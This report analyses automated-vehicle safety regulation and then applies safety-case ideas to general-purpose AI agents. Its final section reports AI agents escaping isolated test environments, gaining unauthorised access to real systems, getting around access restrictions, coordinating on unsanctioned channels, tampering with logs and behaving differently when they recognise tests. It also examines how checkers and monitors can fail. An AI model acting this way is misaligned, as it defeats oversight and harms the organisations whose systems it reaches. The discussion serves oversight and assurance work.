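### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. So planning was at fault in at least some cases, and perception may have been in others. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software to recognise the zones better and slow down near them, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

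Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and on 9 November three cars drove into a coned-off section of Highway 101, according to the recall filing described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day, another car tried to get past police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has effectively corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

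On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, which Waymo had corrected before filing. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had no permanent remedy for the freeway problem as of 30 November and was keeping its cars off freeways. Waymo had responded similarly in spring, after cars slowed for a flooded road and then drove into the water. NHTSA lists the interim measures as tighter weather limits and updated maps. In both the freeway and flood cases, Waymo gave up part of the ODD because it could no longer support the claim that the car drives safely there.

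The freeway incidents contradicted the claims that the cars stay out of closed lanes and that the June update had solved the problem. The formulas behind the mileage statistics also treat events as independent, but cars with identical software will often fail in the same way at the same place. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May, and three did so on one day in November. This dependence probably matters little for injury crashes scattered over five cities, but the developers may learn little more from ten closed-lane entries at two sites than they would from two.

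The rule of three also gives the amount of driving needed to test a new remedy. Eight entries in 37 days is one every 4.6 days. At the same daily amount of freeway driving, Waymo would need 14 days without an entry to show that the rate had fallen at all, and about 139 to show that it had fallen by 90%. Clustering would lengthen both periods. Waymo cannot collect this evidence while its driverless cars are off the freeways, so its case for returning will have to rely mainly on simulation, closed courses and whatever supervised driving regulators allow.

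## How regulators assess the case

Waymo has to convince California's Department of Motor Vehicles before its cars can return to the state's freeways. A European carmaker has to convince an authority before it sells its first automated car, while US federal law lets the maker certify the car itself. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which are meant to fit both systems. Both require a safety case, but they differ in legal force.

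### Two texts under two agreements

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 UN agreement for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) gives the EU, Japan and South Korea as examples. These countries recognise each other's approvals, so one approval allows sale in many markets. Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It binds manufacturers in a country only once that country writes it into law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members should start that process and give written reasons if they conclude they cannot adopt the text. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations.

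Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported an expected delay of about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, allows six months for objections. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object.

### From the audit to the road

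The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records the commission's negotiations, where Japan's co-chair explained that the texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Assessors therefore spend much of their time judging documents and procedures.

Regulators audit the company's safety management system, its procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the cars leave service. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority checks that the company's safety policy covers its principles, the inherent risks of the technology, the organisation's structure, its commitment to safety and its safety culture. In the parked-van example, an auditor might ask who can change the number of candidate trajectories and whether such a change triggers new tests.

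Checking whether staff follow the procedures is harder. Some amendments proposed in July 2026 to the guidance would make this part of the audit less demanding. One would replace the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training with a reference to having and maintaining training plans.

The assessor also has to decide whether the test environments are credible. For the parked van, the most useful document would be the comparison between real passes and their simulated copies, because the 8,000 simulated passes prove little without it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objects that the January draft also requires records of individual simulation engineers' qualifications. The objection seems fair, since a simulator's agreement with real driving is better evidence than its engineers'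 qualifications.

The safety case must describe the system, explain the safety concept and set out claims, arguments and evidence. An independent reviewer must assess it before the authority does. The Alliance points out that the January draft does not specify what qualifications the reviewer needs or whether they must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers, as ISO 26262 does. Waymo already uses such reviewers, who share the company's interest in releasing the software.

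Countries may add confirmatory tests, on a track or on the road. These cannot verify a small failure rate. Suppose an authority has the car pass a van with a hidden dummy 30 times. A planner that drives too fast in 1% of passes, a failure rate ten times the limit in the worked case, has a 74% chance of completing all 30 without a failure. Such tests are much better at checking the maker's other evidence. If the maker's simulator predicts the wrong approach speed in one pass out of ten, 30 tests have a 96% chance of exposing at least one discrepancy.

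After approval, the maker reports on the cars in service. Sandhu and colleagues describe prompt reports of critical events, follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and annual reports of safety data. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the ODD. The Alliance considers the injury threshold in the January draft too broad, because "medical attention" could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy.

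Regulators would also like warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested two candidates, following distance and time to collision, on the large US study of everyday driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. For a randomly picked crash and stretch of normal driving, following distance ranks the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time, and time to collision does so 83% of the time. Most alarms from either measure would still be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes, but a change in the number of alarms after an update could be informative.

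In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no corresponding requirement. Until the drafters fix these mismatches, two competent authorities could check different things and approve the same car for different reasons.

### The competent and careful human driver

The central standard requires an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and to "perform at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

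The text does not define this driver numerically. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the official guidance, treats the driver as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver or with good driving practice, or combine several approaches. The proposal does not presume that any of these is better than the others.

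The choice of test can decide whether a collision counts as avoidable. For example, a car may be passing a van at 35 km/h when someone steps out 10 metres ahead. The UN's older model driver for cut-ins needs 1.15 seconds to start braking. The car travels 11 metres in that time, so this driver hits the pedestrian at full speed. An automated driving system (ADS) that needs half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s² hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. The ADS does better than the reference driver, so a test built on that comparison would class the collision as unavoidable. But the same ADS would have stopped in time if it had been travelling at 28 km/h.

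A maker would find the problem by comparing approach speeds with those of careful drivers. The guidance allows both methods, so the assessor has to notice what the maker's chosen method leaves out.

### Does a neural planner face extra requirements?

The new UN rules contain one statement on artificial intelligence that particularly affects learned planners. It is an assumption that the software does not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time. Sandhu and colleagues call this a prohibition, although an assumption is weaker than a ban. CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), a paper from the supplier and carmaker associations, sought to clarify the statement before the working party approved the drafts.

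The statement has little effect on current robotaxis, because their makers train the networks beforehand and install them with fixed weights. It would rule out a planner that retrained itself on the road each time the fallback intervened, as the simulated rover in Neural Simplex does.

Otherwise a neural planner and a hand-written one face the same requirements. The UN working group that maintains the texts has a mandate to write performance-based and technology-neutral rules. According to a May draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the guidance document's explanations and examples add no new obligations. The latest version is dated 13 November 2026, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date.

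An earlier UN document, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), does address AI specifically. It recommends that makers validate AI systems before deployment and that updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. It is only guidance, and both recommendations would be sensible for hand-written software too. The second also does not specify how large a change counts as significant, which is hard to judge when changing one search setting can affect the driving more than retraining the network does.

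Equal requirements can still mean more work for the maker of a learned planner, because it has no written speed rule to show the assessor. Some governments are also considering rules specific to AI. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine end-to-end systems and consider specific requirements for them. It was concerned that outsiders cannot see how such a system decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that accident investigators may be unable to find the cause. The Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI, covering data, model development, testing and changes. The authority would not have to approve every model update separately, but it would depend even more on the company's procedures.

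European law may also come to treat planners that contain neural networks differently from other planners. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to the rules on vehicle approval, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new approval rules. Because the Act defines AI broadly, the resulting requirements might also apply to planners without neural networks.

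### Approval before sale

The EU has had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The current version of the regulation, which includes amendments, dates from 24 March 2026. The manufacturer submits its safety concept and test results, and an approval authority or a technical service working for it audits the company and tests the vehicle. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon.

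Unlike the UN texts, the European act suggests a numerical target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though makers can use other measures if they can justify them. At an average of 25 mph, this is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the American rate that RAND used. Showing that a vehicle meets this target by driving alone would take 750 million miles without a death, nearly three times Waymo's total. An authority that approves a new vehicle against this figure is therefore relying on the argument and the simulations.

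Approval before sale is only as strict as the tests it relies on. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, criticised the draft of the 2022 act for concentrating on encounters with other vehicles. In its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)*, ETSC objects that the tests used average walking and cycling speeds as maximum speeds. A car could then pass even if it avoided only the slower half of pedestrians.

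Say a pedestrian comes into view from behind the parked van, two metres to the side of the car's path. At 5 km/h the pedestrian takes 1.44 seconds to reach the path, and a car doing 28 km/h covers 11.2 metres in that time. The car needs 8.9 metres to stop, so it can avoid the collision. A pedestrian running at 10 km/h reaches the path in half the time, during which the car covers only 5.6 metres, so it cannot stop in time.

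Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation before a vehicle may drive itself. The vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally", and ministers must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company stays responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or to give information that is false or misleading, which addresses a weakness of any system that relies on the maker's documents. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

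China also approves vehicles before sale, and in December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, each for specified roads. China is preparing a mandatory national standard for automated driving. Its delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. More detail should help two assessors reach the same result, although developers can also tune their systems to detailed tests.

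Regulation 185 sets competence requirements for approval authorities. Switzerland asked whether these also bind a country that only accepts another's approval under mutual recognition, and the British delegate replied that they bind only the authority that grants it. This is practical, because otherwise every country would need its own experts. But a manufacturer can choose where to apply, so approval from one lenient authority could let it sell in all the other countries.

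British officials have examined whether an authority could approve a supplier's ADS as a separate unit, which carmakers could then install in several models without repeating the whole assessment. They see advantages in this, but warn that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. In the parked-van case, the safe speed depends on the vehicle braking at 6 m/s². If a carmaker put the same ADS into a heavier vehicle with weaker brakes, the supplier's approval would no longer support the claim that this speed is safe.

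### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, without prior government approval. The law requires these standards to use objective terms, and none yet covers how well an automated driving system drives. A robotaxi with ordinary controls can therefore meet every federal standard even if no one in government has seen its safety case. A vehicle that does not meet the standards, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption for full commercial use. Each exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

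The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced on 5 February, would require a safety case. The maker would have to describe the hardware, software and ODD, include its hazard analyses and acceptance criteria, and explain how the ADS handles pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a rule requiring a safety case for each version of an ADS. Makers would submit the safety case only on request.

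The bill went to two House committees, and Congress has not enacted it. Earlier versions from 2017 and 2021 also failed to become law. The bill's deadline for a rule on crash data had passed by October 2026. That rule would make it easier to compare companies because all of them would have to report the miles they drive, which only Waymo now does voluntarily.

Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* identifies a legal problem with the safety case. Federal standards have to be objective, but the bill describes the required abilities with words like "appropriately" and "sufficient", which reasonable people can interpret differently. NHTSA could write objective rules about what topics a safety case must cover, but it would be much harder to write one about whether the argument is convincing. A company could go to court if the agency rejected its safety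 case.

For now, NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance, which it plans to publish in chapters, possibly including one on safety cases. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments, which are due by 31 July 2027. In January 2025 the agency also proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety processes. NHTSA also plans a rule on assessing ADS performance, but it acknowledged in the AV STEP proposal that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist".

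California fills part of the gap by requiring permits. A company needs one from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Under the 2018 deployment rules, the company describes the ODD and certifies that, based on its own tests, it is satisfied that the cars are safe. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

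The state's strongest power is to withdraw permission. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely in 2023, but in November 2026 it only barred Waymo from freeways. The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from prohibiting the sale of an ADS whose maker has developed a safety case. Sidley thinks states might still be able to revoke a licence for cars already in use, so a ban like the one on freeways could survive, depending on the particular state rule.

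### What the industry objected to in February 2026

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption of Regulation 26 but raised several objections to putting it into American law. It considers the competent and careful driver currently impossible to measure, and would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk instead. The regulation's text justifies this criticism, because it lets two manufacturers choose very different drivers. But "unreasonable risk" is not quantified either. A driver model at least gives a result for a particular gap and speed, and others can dispute its reaction time.

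The Alliance also objects to absolute wording, above all the requirement that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". Testing cannot prove that something never happens. In the worked case, the developers accept one collision per 5 million km with people who step out when the car is going too fast. Their safety case could show that this risk is reasonable and also, on a literal reading of the requirement, that the car violates it.

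Defenders of the wording can point to the word "cause", which excludes collisions that other people bring about. The text also requires the ADS to reduce the severity of collisions it cannot avoid, so its drafters clearly expected some to happen. These points answer the objection about reckless drivers and the limits of braking, but they don't address a rare perception error that makes the car hit someone. For those cases, the Alliance's suggestion to judge collisions by whether the risk was unreasonable fits the rest of the regulation better.

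The Alliance also objects that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the text requires. It adds that the text gives no timetable for decisions and no way to appeal. It would prefer NHTSA to review documents and audit companies, and to concentrate on cars already in service.

The concern that regulators have too few qualified assessors is plausible. A competent assessor of the parked-van case would have to spot the badly scaled reward, the mismatch in the number of candidates and the untested assumption about warning distance. Few people outside the companies have the experience to do this, and the UN workshops where countries can compare how they apply the rules began only in October 2026. Still, a shortage of assessors is a reason to train more, and reviewing documents after launch takes much the same expertise as reviewing them before.

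The Alliance's last major concern is confidentiality. A safety case reveals design choices, test methods and suppliers, and an assessor who has seen one company's work might judge a competitor by it. American courts can also order companies to disclose internal documents, so a frank list of known weaknesses could become evidence against the company that wrote it. This is a serious problem for methods like Assurance 2.0, which depend on engineers recording every doubt. The Alliance asks for confidentiality agreements, protection for internal safety analyses in court and, where appropriate, redacted public versions. Those versions could be useful to the public if they kept the acceptance criteria and results, which Waymo's published framework leaves out.

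### When nobody checks the case

Safety advocates object to the American approach for the opposite reason. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a company could write a weak safety case, certify that it was complete and start selling cars. The bill does not require an independent reviewer, so if NHTSA never asked for the document, the company's own staff could be the only people who ever looked for defeaters.

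Supporters of self-certification reply that the maker remains fully responsible, and that NHTSA can demand documents, open investigations and order recalls. These powers work only if the agency learns what happened. In its first report to NHTSA on the October 2023 collision, Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The company later paid a criminal fine for the false report.

They also argue that waiting for approval leads to more deaths and injuries. At Waymo's crash rate, robotaxis would have about 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 377 for human drivers, so a delay of that many miles would mean 310 additional crashes. But a fleet with twice the human rate would cause 377 additional crashes over the same distance. Before launch, the authority does not know which kind of fleet it is assessing. Approval is worth the delay only if the assessors can tell the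 two apart, so their competence matters more than the length of the documents they receive.

Self-certification is compatible with outside review. NHTSA could request a random sample of safety cases each year and have independent specialists examine them, without delaying every launch. Companies would have to prepare each case knowing that it might be reviewed. The bill already lets the agency request safety cases, but it doesn't set a minimum number of requests or provide for specialists to review the cases.

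## What carries over to certifying general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out whatever task its user describes, often by running commands and using websites. Like the makers of learned planners, its developers can test its behaviour but cannot trace it to a specification. Some developers have begun to use safety cases, and in September 2026 six American companies agreed with the White House to let outsiders audit their safety controls.

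Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why some customers receive wrong invoices and fix the problem. The agent can read and edit the shop's code, run commands on a test server and open web pages. Like a vehicle planner, it works in a loop. The model proposes a command, the server runs it, and the model uses the result to propose the next one.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

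Two 2024 papers introduced safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and their definitions of a safety case are close to the one in UL 4600. Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe it as a rationale that a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm" in a particular setting. Marie Buhl and colleagues describe it as a structured argument that a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes both definitions.

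Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: safeguards around the system would prevent a catastrophe.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves well.
- Deference: AI advisers with a good record judge the system to be safe.

A vehicle that cannot exceed walking pace would support an inability argument, and a simplex architecture would support a control argument. Inability is probably the easiest to test, but the argument stops holding as models improve. Arthur Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, but in 2026 several models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

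The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. In 2025 Benjamin Hilton and colleagues listed open problems, including how far current training encourages deceptive behaviour. Feakins and colleagues think this literature has borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering but too little of the method. Most of it describes arguments made shortly before release, based on tests that found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, the case would begin before training, for instance with a decision to change the training so that the model learns less about weapons.

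They also criticise a published example that uses test evidence to directly support the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument linking the evidence to the claim. The equivalent for the parked van would be to cite 8,000 simulated passes in support of a claim about real streets without arguing that the simulated streets represent real ones.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional safety cases assume fixed boundaries and known failure modes, whereas developers discover what a language model can do only after training it. They therefore propose new templates for claims, arguments and evidence. They also point out that a business may build its system on another company's model, which can change without notice. Carmakers decide when to install new weights, but a shop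 owner whose agent runs on such a model may not know that it has changed. A contract that guarantees a fixed version would solve this particular problem without new theory.

Developers have published parts of such arguments. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months. The company has also begun to publish separate reports about its models' behaviour, including failures.

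### Eight parts of the driving case

The table lists the counterparts for an agent like the one in the shop.

| Part of the driving case | Counterpart for the agent | Assumption in driving | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Permitted tasks, tools, accounts and web addresses | Makers can describe the conditions, and the car cannot alter the boundary | Partly, for tools and addresses |
| Hazard list | List of harmful actions | Nearly all harm comes from the vehicle's motion | No |
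| Fallback | Stop the agent, withdraw its access, restore a saved copy | A stopped car is usually safe | Only where the system can undo every change |
| Checker | Program that accepts or rejects each command | Physics limits what can happen next | No, but fixed rules can replace part of it |
| Scenario tests | Practice jobs in an isolated copy | The system behaves the same in tests and in service | Uncertain |
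| Exposure statistics | Harmful actions per job | There is a common unit and a human baseline, and most failures are independent | Mostly not |
| Incident reporting | Searches of the agent's records, and disclosure | Crashes leave damage and witnesses | Often not |
| Independent assessment | Outside auditors | Assessors have standards to apply and, in many countries, legal powers | Not yet |

### Open-ended tasks and failed boundaries

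Developers could define the agent's ODD by task, such as "repairs to online shops", or by access, such as "the test server and these 20 web addresses". A definition by task excludes very little. For example, a wrong invoice might lead the agent to a tax authority's website, a bank or a customer's mailbox. If the agent has 50 sensible commands to choose from at each step, there are about 10¹⁷ possible sequences of ten commands. A limit on access is much easier to check because it applies whatever the task involves.

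But limits on access can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

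At Anthropic, human error opened the boundary, whereas OpenAI's agents got through it themselves. Driving has plenty of errors like Anthropic's. A car can stray outside its ODD, as Waymo's cars did in closed freeway lanes, but it does not look for weaknesses in the boundary. An agent may, so its developers have to test the boundary against the agent itself and repeat the tests whenever a more capable model replaces the old one.

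Shrinking the ODD after an incident carries over to general-purpose agents. After the unintended actions it reported in October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, much as Waymo took its cars off the freeways.

### Hazards that depend on permission

A car injures people mainly by hitting them, so analysts can work through a list of ways it might move wrongly. The shop's agent could delete orders, reveal customers' addresses, spend money or send false information to an authority, and these harms have no common mechanism.

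Many dangerous actions by an agent also look exactly like useful work. Anthropic sorts Claude's unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, into four categories. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Submitting a form or downloading data is harmless if somebody has authorised it, so the danger depends on the circumstances, as it does when a passenger tells a car to reverse.

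Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these actions minimal. A safety case limited to catastrophes, the usual focus of the frontier literature, might leave them out. Like near misses in driving, they are still useful evidence, because they contradict the claim that the agent respects access restrictions. Nobody knows how well an agent's behaviour with a website fee predicts its behaviour when much more is at stake.

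### Stopping and undoing

A car can move only a short distance in one planning cycle, so decision logic can calculate every position the car might reach. Physics puts no such limit on what an AI agent can do with one command, which might correct a comma, erase a shop's order history or send 10,000 emails.

The simplex proof still works wherever the developers can define a recoverable set. On the test server, the system can save a copy of the server before each command and restore it if something goes wrong. A good copy always exists, whatever commands the agent runs, as long as the agent cannot access the saved copies. The guarantee covers only the server itself, because restoring a copy does not recall an email or make a stolen password secret again.

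Stopping can also cause harm. If the agent halts halfway through converting the live order database, the shop may be unable to take orders. The equivalent of pulling over might be to finish the conversion or reverse it, and the system has to choose correctly. The right choice differs from job to job, so developers cannot verify one fallback for everything the agent might do.

Agents do have an advantage over cars because most software work can wait. A vehicle's checker must decide within a fraction of a second, but the shop's system can hold an irreversible action until somebody approves it. If the job includes five such actions and each takes a minute to review, the owner spends five minutes. A supplier that reviewed a million such jobs a day would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. It could leave the reviews to its customers instead, but people who approve dozens of harmless requests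 may stop reading them.

### What a checker can decide

A checker can reliably enforce rules that do not depend on a command's purpose, such as a list of permitted addresses. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating foundation models as constrained assistants and checking their output independently wherever engineers can specify what is correct. Even simple rules need care, because in another of Anthropic's four categories, Claude used outside web services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

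Other decisions require understanding the job. Whether the agent may submit a tax form depends on what the owner asked for and who is entitled to sign it. The developers would probably use another language model to judge this. If that checker is a copy of the agent's model, both may misread the owner's request in the same way. Even a small share of such common-cause failures removes most of the benefit of adding a checker, as it does in a vehicle.

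Commands can also be harmful together even if each is acceptable alone. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) study this problem in telephone networks, where one AI program may increase capacity while another saves energy by withdrawing the equipment the first one needs. A simulation of the network can predict an action's result, but it does not determine whether the system should allow the action. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each accepted decision and checking the decision again when those assumptions change.

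The shop could have the same problem if one agent rewrote the invoices to use a table of tax rates and a second agent deleted the table as obsolete. A checker that judged each command by itself might accept both. Belter and Głąbowski's idea is promising, but they offer only an initial design and have not yet evaluated it experimentally.

### Tests that the agent may recognise

Agents are easier to simulate than cars in one respect, because the developers can copy the shop's server almost exactly, while nobody can copy a city's pedestrians. But a test is evidence about normal use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. A planner might react to unrealistic details in simulated images, but a language model can also detect from the wording of a job that it is being tested.

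Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment by the research organisation Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work for an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious, and the reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones do not, which makes the effect harder to detect.

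Test evidence can be considerably weaker if the agent recognises even some of the tests. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 practice jobs without a harmful action. This would ordinarily show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. If the agent recognises 90% of the jobs as tests and always behaves well in those, only about 300 jobs provide evidence about normal use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The developers do not know what share of the jobs the agent recognises, so they cannot simply correct for it.

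An agent can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In Anthropic's four security incidents, Claude had been told that real systems were part of a simulation. An agent that is willing to attack simulated targets may therefore do real damage if somebody misconfigures the test.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling ordinary use and testing for problems in advance complement each other, as fleet data and closed-course tests do for cars.

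### Harm per job, and copies that fail together

Waymo can compare its injuries per million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. AI agents have no equally natural unit, and the choice of unit can greatly change the measured rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four in total, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave Claude little or no opportunity to cause such an incident. Dividing a car's collisions with hidden pedestrians by all the kilometres it drives, including those on motorways, would similarly lower its collision rate.

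General-purpose agents also lack a human baseline. Police records give a rough estimate of how often drivers injure people, but no comparable records exist of how often programmers exceed their permissions. Lee and colleagues note that developers often compare an AI system with people or older software that nobody formally certified. The claim that the system is no less safe than what it replaces is then weak, because nobody knows how safe that was.

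Agents could accumulate experience quickly. A service that handles a million jobs a day needs only three days without a harmful action to show that the rate is below one in a million. This assumes that the developers notice every harmful action. If they notice only one in five, they need 15 days. At a rate of one in a million, the service would still take about one harmful action a day, so a widely used agent needs a much stricter limit per job than a little-used one.

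The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. All copies of an agent share one model, so a request that misleads one copy will probably mislead many. For *n* runs whose outcomes have a correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent runs:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ)

If the outcomes of 1,200 test runs have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, they give about as much information as 10 independent runs. Failures can also be correlated across cars with identical software, as Waymo's freeway incidents showed, but those cars do not plan together. According to METR, OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face over several days. Testing each agent by itself would not have measured the risk of such cooperation.

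### Finding out what happened

A serious car crash leaves damage and often a witness, so the police or the victim can report it even if the manufacturer does not. Unauthorised access to a computer may go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began reviewing its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August, when it was assembling transcripts for METR.

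The transcripts are a major advantage over driving because they contain every command and often the model's written reasoning, whereas a crash investigator has to infer why a planner chose a trajectory. But the written reasoning may not describe what determined the action. Greenblatt also reports that the agents in the OpenAI incident tried to tamper with logs, so the records are dependable evidence only if the agent cannot change them.

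METR has called for independent investigations after such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people and whether copies colluded. They would then look for the root cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the planned remedy would remove it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. For its own work on the Hugging Face incident, three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They produced an independent account of the agents' behaviour, but six days is short compared with transport accident investigations. METR also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas American crash investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence.

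### What the White House accord asks of auditors

On 29 September 2026, the chief executives or other leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
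- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

The auditor asks whether the controls work as designed, which is narrower than the top claim of a safety case. Controls that work as designed can still be inadequate, just as a car can be dangerous without any fault. An auditor of the shop's agent might confirm that the checker blocks every address outside the permitted list without asking whether the list is too long.

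The accord creates no legal duty, although President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Under the UN's vehicle regulations, by contrast, an authority audits the maker, assesses its safety case and can order its own tests.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to each have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start before there are standards to audit against. They have no deadline for finishing.

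The accord also does not define who may do this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. An auditor might agree to examine only a few controls, or might have helped design them. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is correct. Vehicle assessors can at least refer to UL 4600 or ISO 26262, though they still disagree about a great deal.

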